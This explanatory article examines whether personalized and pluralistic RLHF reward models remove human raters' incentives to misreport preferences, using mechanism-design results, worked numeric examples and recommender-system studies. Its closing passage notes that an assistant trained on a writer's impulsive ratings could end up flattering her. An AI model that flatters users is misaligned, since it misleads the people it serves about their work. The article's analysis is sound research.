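# Personalized and pluralistic reward models and raters' incentives to misreport

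## Raters, reward models and the reasons to misreport

Companies train AI assistants partly on human judgments. A rater reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one. Learning from these choices is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Most versions of RLHF assume that the choices reflect raters' true preferences. But when many raters' choices shape one model, each rater can pull it toward her own preferences by exaggerating them. Researchers have recently begun to fit a separate preference model to each person or group. This could remove the motive to exaggerate, since nobody gains by misreporting her preferences to a model that serves only her. Whether it does depends on how much other people's data still shape each model.

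A *rater* is anyone whose judgments of model outputs are used in training, from a paid annotator who never uses the finished product to a user who compares two replies in a chat window.

### From comparisons to a trained model

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, take an example from PRISM, a public dataset of people's feedback on language models. The question was who the South African president is. One model answered Jacob Zuma; another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions change. The rater preferred the second answer. From many such choices developers fit a *reward model*, a learned function that scores outputs by how much people are likely to prefer them. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model:

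P(A beats B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

If answer A has reward 2 and answer B has reward 1, the difference is 1 and A wins 73 percent of the time. Rewards of 102 and 101 give the same 73 percent, so comparisons reveal only differences in reward. Fitting the model means finding the rewards that make the recorded choices most likely. For a single pair, if raters picked A in 73 of 100 comparisons, the best-fitting difference is ln(73/27), or about 1. If they picked it in 95, the difference is ln(95/5), or about 2.9. A single click doesn't show how strongly a rater prefers an answer, so the estimate of strength comes from how consistently people choose it.

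Developers then use the reward to train the *policy*, the model that writes the answers. Training maximizes reward minus a penalty, with weight τ, for drifting away from a reference policy, usually the model as it stood before this stage. The best policy under this objective gives each answer a probability proportional to its probability under the reference policy times e^(r/τ), where r is the answer's reward. When the penalty is weak, even a modest difference in reward can make the policy choose one answer almost every time. Suppose the reference policy produces A and B equally often and A's reward is 1 higher than B's. The trained policy produces A 73 percent of the time with τ = 1 and 98 percent of the time with τ = 0.25. Some developers skip the explicit reward model and use direct preference optimization, which adjusts the policy on the comparisons themselves. Liu and colleagues derive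 that method from the same objective and the same choice formula, so raters have much the same influence over the policy.

### Why a rater overstates

Suppose Ana and Ben share an assistant. Its developer asks each of them how formal it should be, from 0 to 10, and uses the average. Ana wants 6 and Ben wants 4.

| | Ana reports | Ben reports | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both truthful | 6 | 4 | 5 |
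| Ana overstates | 8 | 4 | 6 |

If Ana reports 8, she gets exactly what she wants. Ben can exaggerate in response, and the escalation stops only when she reports 10 and he reports 0. The average is then 5 again, but the data now show extreme preferences that neither of them holds. When their true preferences are less symmetrical, the escalation also changes the average. If Ben had wanted 5, truthful reports would have averaged 5.5, but the same escalation would have ended at 5.

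Pairwise comparisons don't record how strong a preference is, but Ana can still overstate hers. Suppose she and Ben each compare a formal answer with a casual one 100 times. Ana mildly prefers the formal answer and truthfully picks it 60 times, while Ben picks it 30 times. The formal answer wins 90 of the 200 comparisons, so the fitted reward slightly favors the casual one. If Ana picks the formal answer every time, she still reports correctly which answer she usually prefers but exaggerates how reliably she prefers it. The formal answer then wins 130 of 200 comparisons. If the reference policy favors neither answer and τ = 1, the share of formal answers rises from 45 to 65 percent. With τ = 0.25, it rises from 31 to 92 percent.

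Other rules besides averaging share this weakness. In *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) let raters state a probability for each of two answers. One rule they consider takes the lowest probability any rater gave to each answer, then rescales the two so they sum to 100%. In their example, one rater honestly puts the answers at 60–40 and everyone else puts them at 20–80, which yields 33–67. If the first rater instead claims 87–13, the result is 60–40, which exactly matches her own view no matter how many others disagree. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) prove that raters can also manipulate existing RLHF methods designed for diverse preferences.

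How many raters would misreport is less clear. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists strategy, inattention and ideology among the things that may influence a rater's labels. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) treats annotators as strategic "once they understand the aggregation rule", but a contractor paid by the hour may know nothing about the rule and care little about the product. A motive to misreport is more plausible for people who use the model regularly and for those who want it to favor their side of a public dispute.

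### What counts as a misreport

A *misreport* is feedback, or a claim of group membership, that differs from the truth and that the rater chooses for its effect on the outcome. Kleine Buening and colleagues make this precise for comparisons. Each rater has a true reward function. A truthful rater's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula with that function, and a misreporting rater's choices follow the same formula with some other function. The pairs she sees stay fixed. Write U for the expected reward, by her true function, of the policy that training produces. The method is *strategyproof* if

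U(truth, others' data) ≥ U(misreport, others' data)

for every rater, every misreport and every possible set of data from the others. Under such a method a rater can answer honestly without guessing what anyone else will do. The method is *approximately strategyproof*, or ε-strategyproof, if a misreport never gains her more than a stated amount ε. The pooled comparisons above fail the strict test by a measurable margin. Ana's true reward difference is ln(60/40), about 0.41, and with τ = 1 her misreport raises the share of formal answers by 20 percentage points, which is worth about 0.08 to her. Pooling is therefore not ε-strategyproof for any ε below 0.08.

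The definition comes from economics, where mechanism designers apply it to auctions and elections. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) apply it to the step that combines people's stated preferences. They restate it as a condition on the *menu* of outcomes each person can reach by changing her own report. In their view, ordinary RLHF already makes a collective choice among conflicting preferences but largely sidesteps the question of how it should do so.

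Misreporting differs from error. Kleine Buening and colleagues define misreports over choice probabilities rather than individual clicks, because otherwise a rater who reversed a noisy label to correct it would count as a manipulator. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) models a careless rater as one who reads each pair carefully with some fixed probability and otherwise picks one of the two responses at random. If she would choose A 90 percent of the time when reading carefully, and she reads carefully in 80 percent of cases, she chooses A 82 percent of the time overall. The fitted reward difference drops from 2.2 to 1.5. Unlike Ana's exaggeration, which makes her preference look stronger, this kind of carelessness makes a preference look weaker.

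Other raters have no settled view to report, or form one on the spot under the influence of the wording. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) suggests testing whether people answer the same way at different times and under different framings, and giving less weight to those who do not. This is a sensible remedy for error, but it may backfire against strategic raters, because a rater who always picks the formal answer passes every consistency check and gains weight. The choice data alone cannot show that she is exaggerating. A common statistical model multiplies each reward difference by a reliability factor for the rater, and a single rater's choices determine only the product, so an overstated weak preference can look just like a strong preference reported with ordinary care.

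Honest disagreement between raters needs no correction. If one user prefers formal answers and another prefers casual ones, a single reward model fitted to both scores the two styles nearly equally and satisfies neither user, as *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) illustrates. *PEBS* (2026) similarly objects that the pooled model fits an average rater who matches no actual rater. Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues (2026) observe in *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* that standard RLHF treats such disagreement as noise around one shared goal. Most work on personalization set out to solve this problem, and any effect on raters' incentives is a by-product.

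### Four designs

A *pluralistic* reward model is a reward model, or set of them, that represents several conflicting preferences instead of one average. It is *personalized* if some of its parameters are fitted to one rater's data and used for that rater. Designs differ in which parameters depend on whose data.

The most fully personalized design gives every rater a complete model fitted to her data alone, which requires a lot of data from each rater. After *One Adapts to Any* (2026) drops the least active participants in PRISM, 1,287 people remain, with an average of six conversations each. Park and colleagues compare the number of parameters in a linear version. With 1,000 raters and 4,096 features of each answer, separate models need about 4.1 million parameters, while models built from eight shared dimensions need about 41,000. The nearest current example is InMyStyle, the system in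 *Small Is Enough* (2026), which stores a small add-on for each user beside a frozen language model. It is not a personalized reward model, because it trains the add-on on the user's own writing rather than on comparisons.

Most personalized reward models take a second approach, which combines a *shared component*, learned from many raters and used in everyone's model, with a few *private parameters* fitted to one rater's data. In *LoRe* (2025), the shared component is a small set of basic reward functions, and the private parameters are the weights each user gives them. Two users' models might both use one basic reward for brevity and another for technical detail, but weight them differently. The model in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) has far more shared parameters than private ones, so that a new user needs to provide only a few examples. The shared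 component can also be a starting point. According to *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026), the method in *One Adapts to Any* first learns an initial setting of the parameters, then fine-tunes it for each user.

Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, split each user's weights further, into a population average and a personal deviation. A penalty on large deviations pulls every user toward the average, which statisticians call *shrinkage*. On 200 users of the Community Alignment dataset, with a median of 225 comparisons each, the fitted model was about three percentage points more accurate at predicting unseen choices than an off-the-shelf reward model. Setting every personal deviation to zero changed its accuracy by less than a tenth of a point. (LoRe did worse than the off-the-shelf model in the same test; a preprocessing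 bug had affected its published accuracies.) The method did recover strong individual tastes that the researchers had planted in synthetic data, but it may have missed weaker ones in the real data. If the pattern is general, a user of such a system gets nearly all of her benefit from the shared component, so that is the part she would have reason to influence.

A third design fits one model per group. With *learned groups*, the algorithm infers the groups from the feedback. Park and colleagues assign each rater to the group whose reward makes her recorded choices most likely, so the same choices determine her group and help to set that group's reward. Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha (2026), in *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity*, tried this approach with 21 raters of text summaries and two groups. The group models picked the preferred summary 53.2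 and 52.7 percent of the time, only slightly more often than a pooled model, at 52.1 percent. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) uses two, three or five representative reward models to cover all of a robot's users. With *declared groups*, the rater states a category such as age or profession. The experiments in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025) come close to this by varying the demographics of the people who supply the feedback and comparing the resulting models. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) notes that any grouping faces a tradeoff, because fine groups leave too little data and coarse ones hide differences among their members.

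Finally, a developer may learn personal rewards and then merge them into one policy for everybody, using a rule called the *aggregation step*. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) uses a jury of personal reward models. Each model ranks a set of candidate answers, and a voting rule picks the winner. With simulated jurors from three different centuries, four voting rules agreed on the most frequent winner for only one question in three. On a question about gender equality, two rules favored one answer and two favored another. Kleine Buening and colleagues also fit a separate reward to each rater, but they combine the fitted parameters with a median.

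### What a rater can change, and whether she cares

A rater has a motive to misreport when some false report would change what training produces in a way she truly prefers. Whether a false report can change what training produces depends on the system's design.

| Design | What her report can change | Why she might care |
|---|---|---|
| Separate model per rater | Her own model | She has to live with it |
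| Private parameters on a shared component | Her private parameters and, through the shared component, everyone's model | The shared component limits what her own model can express |
| One model per group | The group she lands in and the reward its members share | Her group's model is the one she gets |
| Personal rewards combined | The one policy that everybody gets | It may differ from the policy she would choose for herself |

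The second half depends on which policies the rater cares about. When everyone gets the same policy, its value to her is how well it answers by her own standards. Personalized training produces many policies, so her utility U has to specify which of them count. A novelist who wants dry prose from her own assistant may care only about her own policy. A campaigner who wants every assistant to describe a border dispute in her side's terms cares about the policies that serve other people, so a perfect model of her own preferences, used only by her, gives her little of what she wants.

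## When a separate model for each rater makes truth the best report

A novelist who cares only about her own assistant seems to have no reason to misreport if the developer trains it only on her comparisons. Economists have a test that explains why and shows which changes to the system would give her a reason. The test uses her menu, which is the set of outcomes she can reach by changing only her own report. A rule is strategyproof exactly when every rater who reports honestly gets her favorite outcome from her menu.

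### The menu condition

In the earlier example, Ana and Ben want formality levels of 6 and 4 from a shared assistant, and the developer averages their reports. If Ben reports 4, Ana can produce any average from 2, by reporting 0, to 7, by reporting 10. That range includes her favorite, 6, but an honest report gets her 5, so averaging fails the test.

Now suppose the developer takes the median of Ana's report, Ben's report and a fixed 5. If Ben reports 4, the result will be between 4 and 5 whatever Ana reports. Her honest report of 6 gives 5, the closest she can get to what she wants. Averaging honest reports also gave 5, but now she can't improve the result by exaggerating.

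The proof takes a few lines. Write f(r, s) for the outcome when Ana reports r and the others report s. Her menu is

M(s) = { f(r, s) : r is any report Ana could make }

Suppose the rule is strategyproof, and let t be Ana's true report. Every outcome on the menu M(s) comes from some report r, and because the rule is strategyproof, reporting t is at least as good for her as reporting r. So f(t, s) is at least as good for her as anything else on the menu. Conversely, suppose that reporting truthfully always gets Ana her favorite outcome from M(s). The menu depends only on what the others report, so a misreport gets her an outcome from the same menu, which cannot be better for her than her favorite.

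*Strategyproofness-Exposing Descriptions of Matching Mechanisms* (Gonczarowski, Heffetz and Thomas, 2022) credits this result to a 1979 paper by the economist Peter Hammond. Auction theorists call a close relative the taxation principle, a name that *Communication Separations for Truthful Auctions* (2024) traces to Roger Guesnerie's work of 1981. In a truthful auction, the other bids can affect the price a bidder pays, but her own bid can affect it only by changing what she wins. Suppose a painting is worth 100 to her and the highest rival bid is 70. If the winner pays the second-highest bid, her menu has two items, the painting for 70 or nothing, and an honest bid of 100 gets her the better one. If the winner pays her own bid, the menu also includes the painting for 71, 72 and so on, and an honest bid buys it for 100, which leaves her no gain.

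In 2026, Wojtowicz and colleagues extended the condition to AI alignment, following an argument about voting from Barberà and Peleg's *Strategy-proof voting schemes with continuous preferences* (1990). They summarize a model by its "impact", a list of numbers that captures how its choices affect people across all the questions it will face. Each person's welfare is the sum of those numbers, weighted by her preferences. They prove that a training method is strategyproof if and only if the other people's reports fix a menu of impacts for each person, and the deployed model has her favorite impact from that menu.

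When everyone shares one model, that model has to be each person's favorite from their own menu. The middle-number rule meets this condition. Ana's menu runs from 4 to 5 and Ben's runs from 5 to 6, so 5 is the best that either can reach. We can use the condition to check a proposed rule, but it does not produce a list of the rules that pass. Wojtowicz and colleagues note that describing all of them explicitly is a long-standing open problem, even when the outcomes are just lotteries over a finite set of options.

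### A menu with every model on it

If Ana cares only about her own model, she is indifferent between two lists of personal models that give her the same one, whatever they give Ben. In *Power and freedom in mechanisms*, Basteck and Lojkine (2025) build their analysis on the distinction between an agent's freedom, which is the menu of outcomes that matter to her, and her power over others, which is her influence on the outcomes that matter to them.

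With fully separate models, Ana's menu contains every model that the developer's method could produce from some set of reports. Ben's reports don't change her menu, and her reports don't affect his model. If the system gives Ana the model she reports liking best, she gets the best one for her by reporting honestly. Basteck and Lojkine describe a dictatorship as a rule under which one agent's menu contains every outcome and everyone else's contains only one. In these terms, each rater is a dictator over her own assistant only.

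This works because models, unlike school places, don't run out, so Ana can choose a formal assistant without limiting Ben's options. Gonczarowski and colleagues discuss a matching rule called serial dictatorship, in which applicants take turns choosing from the places that remain. It is strategyproof too, since no applicant can affect what is left when her turn comes, but each choice leaves fewer places for those who choose later.

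Separate models also serve Ana at least as well as any other strategyproof rule that draws on the same models. Basteck and Lojkine compare strategyproof rules when any outcome could be an agent's favorite. One rule serves an agent at least as well as another in every case exactly when its menu for her always includes everything on the other's. Separate models meet this condition because they put every available model on Ana's menu. But the comparison treats her report as a complete statement of her preferences, and a handful of conversations leaves most of them unstated.

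Raters may not realize when truthful reporting is their best strategy. Gonczarowski and colleagues note that real participants in strategyproof mechanisms often choose strategies that can only hurt them. They propose explaining to each participant that other people's reports determine a menu of options, and that the participant's own report then selects their favorite from it. With a fully separate model for each rater, the explanation is even shorter because other people's reports don't affect the menu.

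### One model for everybody

Making truth the best report is much harder when raters share a single model. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved the central result in the 1970s. It applies to any voting rule that picks one winner from at least three possible winners and lets voters rank the options in any order. Under such a rule, either one voter is a dictator, whose favorite among the possible winners always wins, or some voter can sometimes gain by misreporting.

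Suppose seven raters choose one style for a shared assistant. Each votes for a style, the most popular one wins, and ties go to the formal style. Three raters vote for formal and three for casual. The seventh, Cleo, likes playful best, then casual, then formal. If she votes honestly for playful, the tie stands and she gets formal, the style she likes least. If she votes for casual, casual wins. Her menu contains only formal and casual, and she has to misreport to get the one she prefers. With only two styles, majority rule would give her no reason to misreport, because her vote would either make no difference or secure the style she voted for.

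Developers can adjust a language model's answer probabilities by tiny amounts, so the possible outcomes form a continuum. It is natural to assume that raters' preferences are continuous too, so that a tiny change in the model never causes a large change in how much a rater likes it. This assumption rules out some misreports, but not enough to prevent manipulation. Barberà and Peleg proved that even if voters can hold only continuous preferences, every nondictatorial rule with more than two possible outcomes is open to manipulation. Their theorem is the same as the original when the number of options is finite, but otherwise neither implies the other.

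Stronger limits on preferences make strategyproof rules without a dictator possible. The middle-number rule is strategyproof because Ana and Ben each have one ideal level of formality and like a result less the further it is from that level. Wojtowicz and colleagues assume that welfare is linear in a model's impact, which allows several strategyproof ways to combine raters' preferences, such as a separate vote on each question. Some shared models therefore don't reward misreporting, but the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that a developer who wants honest reports and no dictator has to know something about what raters could want.

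Separate models avoid the theorem in the same way. A full list of personal models is also a single outcome that depends on everyone's reports, and no rater dictates the whole list. The theorem does not apply because we assumed that Ana cares only about her own model, which rules out most of the ways she could rank the lists. If raters could rank the lists in any order, the theorem would apply.

### Four premises

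The case for honesty under separate models therefore rests on assumptions about the rater as well as the system. There are four:

1. The rater cares about no model except the one that serves her.
2. Training fits that model to her data alone.
3. From the models it can offer, the system gives her the one that her reports rank highest.
4. Apart from training models, her reports have no consequences for her, such as a change in her pay or her access to the product.

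If all four conditions hold, the rater gets the best model available by reporting honestly, and she can't gain anything else she values by misreporting. Any one condition can fail while the other three hold.

Even a rater who wants to change other people's assistants has no reason to misreport if her data affects only her own model. But suppose the developer gives Ana a model fitted to her reports alone and also builds a default model for new users from the average of all reports. Ana wants both models to have a formality level of 6, and her dissatisfaction with each is the squared distance from that level. If she honestly reports 6 and Ben reports 4, her own model is at 6, the default is at 5, and her total dissatisfaction is 1. If she instead reports 6.4, her own model is slightly too formal, but the default rises to 5.2 and her total dissatisfaction falls to 0.8, so she gains by exaggerating.

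Shared data can also give a rater a reason to misreport even if she cares only about her own model. Suppose the developer trains two styles, half a point above and half a point below the average report, and gives each rater the style closer to her own report. Ana wants 6 and the other rater wants 4. If both report honestly, the styles are 5.5 and 4.5, and Ana gets 5.5. If she reports 7 instead, the average rises to 5.5, the styles become 6 and 5, and she gets exactly what she wants. She receives the better of the two styles either way, but her misreport raises both. If the developer had fixed the styles at 5.5 and 4.5 before Ana reported, she would have got 5.5 by reporting honestly, and no misreport could have done better. Other people's data can therefore limit what a rater gets without giving her a reason to misreport, as long as her own report does not change those limits.

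Ordinary training can break the third premise even when a model uses only one rater's data, because it penalizes drift from the reference policy. Suppose the reference policy favors neither style and τ = 1. A model fitted to Ana's 60 formal choices out of 100 then gives formal answers 60 percent of the time. By her true reward function, she would be better off with formal answers every time, and she can come very close to that by picking the formal answer in every comparison.

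Pay can lead raters to misreport even when honest choices would train their own models well. Suppose a company pays a bonus whenever a rater's choice matches the majority's, and most raters prefer casual answers. Ana earns the most by always picking the casual answer, although this makes her own assistant more casual than she wants. A contractor who will never use the assistant doesn't even have that reason to answer honestly. Rules about access to the product can also distort choices. If the company restricts accounts whose choices suggest an interest in weapons, a thriller writer may avoid picking the answers that would help her most.

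### Providers with aims of their own

So far the developer has been trying to give each rater what she wants. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition*, study providers that may have other goals. For example, a diagnostic assistant built or sponsored by a drug manufacturer might recommend the manufacturer's own products. They ask when competition between such providers protects users, and whether personalization helps.

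In this model, each provider first commits to how its AI will converse. Each user then chooses a provider, talks to its AI and takes an action, such as prescribing a drug. Providers care which actions users take. In the personalized version, a provider can commit to different behavior for each user. In the anonymous version, all of a provider's users get the same behavior, as with an AI model that anyone can download.

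The main assumption, Weak Market Alignment, is that each provider's payoff is a sum of separate terms, one for each user's action, and that each user's utility is a weighted mix, with no negative weights, of the terms that different providers attach to her action. Some combination of providers must therefore share her aims, even if no single provider does. Under this condition, personalization guarantees that every user does about as well as she would with a perfectly aligned provider that had only the information the providers share. This holds in every equilibrium, meaning every situation in which no provider can gain by changing only its own behavior. The guarantee is exact if the condition holds exactly.

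The proof is by contradiction. Suppose a user is doing worse than that benchmark. Any provider could win her over by offering her the benchmark AI, without changing what other users see. In equilibrium no provider would gain from doing so, so her new action would not raise any provider's term for her. Her own utility is a mix of those terms, so it would not rise either, which contradicts the assumption that she was doing worse than the benchmark.

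Without personalization, the guarantee can fail completely. Suppose, adding numbers to the paper's counterexample, that two users each choose one of 20 options or abstain. A right answer is worth 1 to a user, abstaining is worth 0.1, and a blind guess is worth 0.05 on average. Both providers know the answer. The first earns 0.25 if user one answers correctly and 0.75 if user two abstains; the second earns the same amounts with the users swapped. If both providers stay silent, both users abstain and each provider earns 0.75. A provider that reveals the answer informs both users and earns at most 0.25, so both stay silent. With personalization, the first provider can inform only user one, and the second can inform only user two. Both users then get the answer, and each provider earns 0.25 instead of the 0.75 it earned when both were silent.

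Collina and colleagues tested their assumption on OpinionQA, a dataset of survey questions, with demographic groups as the users and language models as the providers. Mixtures of the models' utilities approximated the groups' utilities well, and adding models improved the fit, although some groups remained harder to match. This is some evidence that models can differ enough to represent a diverse population. It is weaker evidence about companies, since a drug maker's sales targets might not show up in its model's survey answers.

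The guarantee also depends on competition. Collina and colleagues cite earlier work showing that a single informed party with a private channel to each listener can exploit each one by tailoring what it discloses. Collina and colleagues also assume that users' preferences are already known, so no user has to decide what to reveal. A doctor whose only assistant comes from a drug manufacturer faces that decision, and she may do better to hide which arguments persuade her.

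## Why people shade feedback to a model that serves only them

A developer with no aims of its own can still give a rater a reason to misreport. Even if Ana's assistant learns from nobody else, reporting honestly is best for her only if the developer turns her honest reports into the model she likes best, and common training methods don't do that. Users of recommender systems face a similar problem, and many say they shade their feedback by liking or ignoring things to influence what the system shows them next.

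### A penalty that dilutes her preferences

The penalty for drifting from the reference policy weakens the effect of Ana's reports. According to Nathan Lambert's book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, first posted in 2025, most RLHF implementations as of 2026 base this penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Suppose Ana's private model chooses between a formal answer and a casual one. Let q be the probability of the formal answer under the reference policy, p its probability after training, and d the reward difference in its favor that Ana's choices imply. Training picks the p that maximizes

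p·d − τ·[ p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)) ]

The first term is the reward and the bracket is the KL divergence. Many papers write the penalty weight τ as β. Setting the derivative to zero gives

ln(p/(1 − p)) = ln(q/(1 − q)) + d/τ

This is the earlier formula for the best policy, applied to two answers. The table shows how often Ana's model gives the formal answer when the reference policy favors neither answer and her true reward difference is 1.

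| Difference she reports | τ = 2 | τ = 1 | τ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the truth) | 62% | 73% | 98% |
| 3 | 82% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 10 | 99% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

With τ = 1, Ana can report a difference of 3 by picking the formal answer in 95 of 100 comparisons instead of 73. The change is worth 0.22 under her true reward function. Her menu contains every share of formal answers between 0 and 100 percent, but not 100 percent itself, which is her favorite. She can always gain a little more by exaggerating further, so she has no best report.

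Tripling the reported difference has the same effect as dividing τ by three, so Ana's exaggeration weakens a penalty that the developer meant to control.

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) prove a more general result in *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*. In their model, groups of users report a reward for every possible answer, and the developer maximizes total reward minus a penalty for drifting from the original model. Suppose a group likes some answers more than others but gives even its least favorite a positive reward. If reported rewards must add up to 1, the group can gain by moving a little reward from its least favorite answer to its favorite. The trained model then produces the favorite more often and the least favorite less often. The probabilities of the remaining answers either all fall, in which case probability shifts from every other answer to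 the favorite, or all rise, in which case it shifts from the least favorite to every other answer. The group is better off in both cases, whatever other groups report. The proof doesn't require a second group, so the result also covers a private model.

Sun and colleagues remove the incentive to misreport by charging raters for training. For a single rater, the payment would equal the drift penalty. Ana would then want the same thing that training maximizes, so she would do best by reporting her true preferences.

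Exaggeration can benefit a rater even without a drift penalty. Wojtowicz and colleagues study a model that chooses between two options with Bradley–Terry probabilities. If it has exactly Ana's preferences, it still gives her the answer she likes less 27 percent of the time. Exaggerating her preferences brings her welfare closer to the maximum. Reporting truthfully gets her 46 percent of the possible improvement over a coin flip, and tripling the reported difference gets her 91 percent. One remedy is to count only which answer she prefers, not how strongly. A private model would then always give the preferred answer, so she could gain nothing by exaggerating. But it would treat a 51–49 preference the same as a 99–1 preference, and with few comparisons the 51–49 preference may be noise.

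### When exaggeration backfires

Ana should exaggerate only if she wants a weaker penalty than the developer chose. If she values staying close to the reference policy as much as the developer does, training already maximizes what she wants. If she would choose a penalty weight of t for herself, her best report is her true difference times τ/t. With τ = 1 and a true difference of 1, she should report 2 if she would choose t = 0.5. If she would choose t = 2, she should report 0.5, because understating her preference keeps the model closer to the reference.

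Ana might want a strong penalty because reward models make mistakes. Without one, training can settle on a narrow set of answers that score well only because the reward model overrates them, according to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026). Suppose the reference policy gives a good formal answer 49 percent of the time, a casual one 50 percent and a pompous one full of legal Latin 1 percent. Ana values them at 1, 0 and −3. Her feedback has never covered legal Latin, so her reward model scores the pompous answer as extra formal and gives it a 2.

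If she reports honestly and τ = 1, she gets the pompous answer 4 percent of the time, and her average reward is 0.58. If she triples every difference she reports, the model's mistaken score also triples. She then gets the pompous answer 28 percent of the time, and her average reward falls to −0.16, below the 0.46 she would get from the untrained reference policy.

Experiments in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) suggest a safer way to strengthen the effect of her preferences. A developer can train repeatedly, using the latest policy as the new reference each time, instead of lowering the penalty. In theory, three rounds have the same effect as one round with a third of the penalty, and so the same effect as a threefold exaggeration. In the experiments, the two methods scored about equally on the learned reward model, but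 repeated training scored significantly higher on the true reward. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) finds that the penalty can fail to protect quality when a reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that very large errors are not rare enough.

Exaggerating only one preference also distorts tradeoffs. Suppose formality is worth 1 to Ana and correctness is worth 2. If she reports 3 for formality and 2 for correctness, her model will rank a formal wrong answer above a casual correct one. With τ = 1 and an even reference policy, it will give the wrong answer 73 percent of the time, compared with 27 percent if she had reported honestly.

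### Listeners who train their recommendations

Music listeners change their feedback when they expect it to affect what they hear. In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) built a music player and analyzed data from 657 of the 750 people they recruited to use it. Each participant had two five-minute listening sessions and could like, dislike or skip any song. The player chose songs at random, so participants' behavior could not affect what they heard during the sessions.

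The researchers told half the participants that an algorithm would learn their tastes and recommend music to them at the end. They told the other half that the study was about what the general population likes. Before the second session, they also told some participants that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, and others that it would give more weight to listening time. The rest received no such information.

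In the second session, people who expected recommendations gave 3.6 more likes and dislikes than those who did not. They also skipped 3.0 more songs within the first five seconds and spent about a fifth less time on each song. People who thought the algorithm tracked likes and dislikes gave 11.7 of them on average, and those who thought it tracked listening time gave 6.4. A wish to please the researchers is unlikely to explain everything, because those who expected recommendations also made 6.9 more clicks on controls such as pause and back, which the instructions never mentioned. But expecting recommendations did not make people respond more strongly to information about the algorithm, although a simple theory of strategic behavior predicts that it would.

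Afterward, the researchers asked whether participants ever try to "talk" to their algorithms or "hide" things from them in daily life. They had ChatGPT classify the written answers ten times. On average, it classified 47 percent as clearly describing strategic behavior, 28 percent as not describing it and 25 percent as unclear. The estimate for clear cases was unstable, with a standard deviation of 19 percentage points. One participant clicked "like" on a Blink-182 song they hated to hear more punk. Another sometimes withheld a like from a song they enjoyed to keep similar artists from filling their feed.

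Both habits make sense if the algorithm generalizes broadly from single ratings. A private reward model can create the same motive if it is too simple. Suppose Ana wants short answers about coding and long ones about history, but her model has only one setting for length. About 80 percent of her real questions are about coding, but the developer shows her 50 comparisons on each subject. If she answers honestly, she picks short answers half the time. With τ = 1 and an even reference policy, her model then gives short and long answers equally often, so half of its answers are the right length. If she instead picks the short answer in every comparison, her model almost always writes short answers, and about 80 percent of them are the right length.

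The music experiment is stronger evidence about effort than about false ratings. People who rate more songs may be giving honest opinions more often, and Cen and colleagues could not observe anyone's true tastes. Someone comparing two chatbot answers must usually pick one, so she has less room to adjust how much feedback she gives. She may also not know what the developer will infer from her choice, whereas some listeners received an explanation. A paid annotator who will never use the model is most like the listeners who expected no recommendations, while a regular user whose choices train her own assistant is more like the listeners who expected them.

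*Modeling Recommender Ecosystems*, a 2023 analysis of recommender systems, predicts that most users will simply choose the recommendation they like best, but that some may deliberately give inaccurate answers when a system asks about their preferences. A request to compare two chatbot answers is closer to such a question than to an ordinary recommendation.

### Avoiding what they like

Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata (2023), in *Recommending to Strategic Users*, show that people can gain by distorting their behavior even when the platform shares their interests. In their model, the platform shows a user a variety of content, observes what she consumes, takes that behavior at face value and recommends the type it thinks she will like. If the platform recommends more than one type of content and users care enough about the future, then under mild conditions it is not an equilibrium for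 everyone to consume honestly.

Their main example has a majority and a minority who both enjoy mainstream videos. Minority users also like videos made for their own group but dislike those made for the majority. If a minority user watches mainstream videos, the platform may classify her as a majority user and recommend the wrong content, so she skips mainstream videos she would enjoy. She and the platform have the same goal, but because the platform learns her tastes from what she watches, she gives up some entertainment now to get better recommendations later.

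A similar conflict arises if a chatbot user compares two replies and the conversation continues from the one she picks. She may need the casual reply now but want her assistant to be formal in future. The analogy is imperfect because the platform in Haupt and colleagues' example learns about a user by comparing her with other people. It can therefore mistake her for one of the majority, as can personalized models that pull each user toward the average, but a fully private model has no other users to compare her with.

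Haupt and colleagues also surveyed 100 American TikTok users. About 60 percent said they took steps to shape their future feed. Some watched videos that did not interest them to get more of that general type. Twenty-eight said that if TikTok had a private mode that did not affect recommendations, they would watch content they currently avoid, watch things that would otherwise clog their feed, or explore more. This suggests that a simple remedy is to let people use a system without training it. Haupt and colleagues propose doing this automatically for content that reveals little about a user, such as videos that almost everyone likes. An assistant could similarly let Ana continue with the casual reply without recording it as a preference.

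### Impulses and considered aims

Some people shade their feedback because they don't fully trust their own impulses. A writer may enjoy praise for a draft but believe that she needs criticism. If she rates replies by how they make her feel, even a developer who wants to help her may train an assistant that flatters her.

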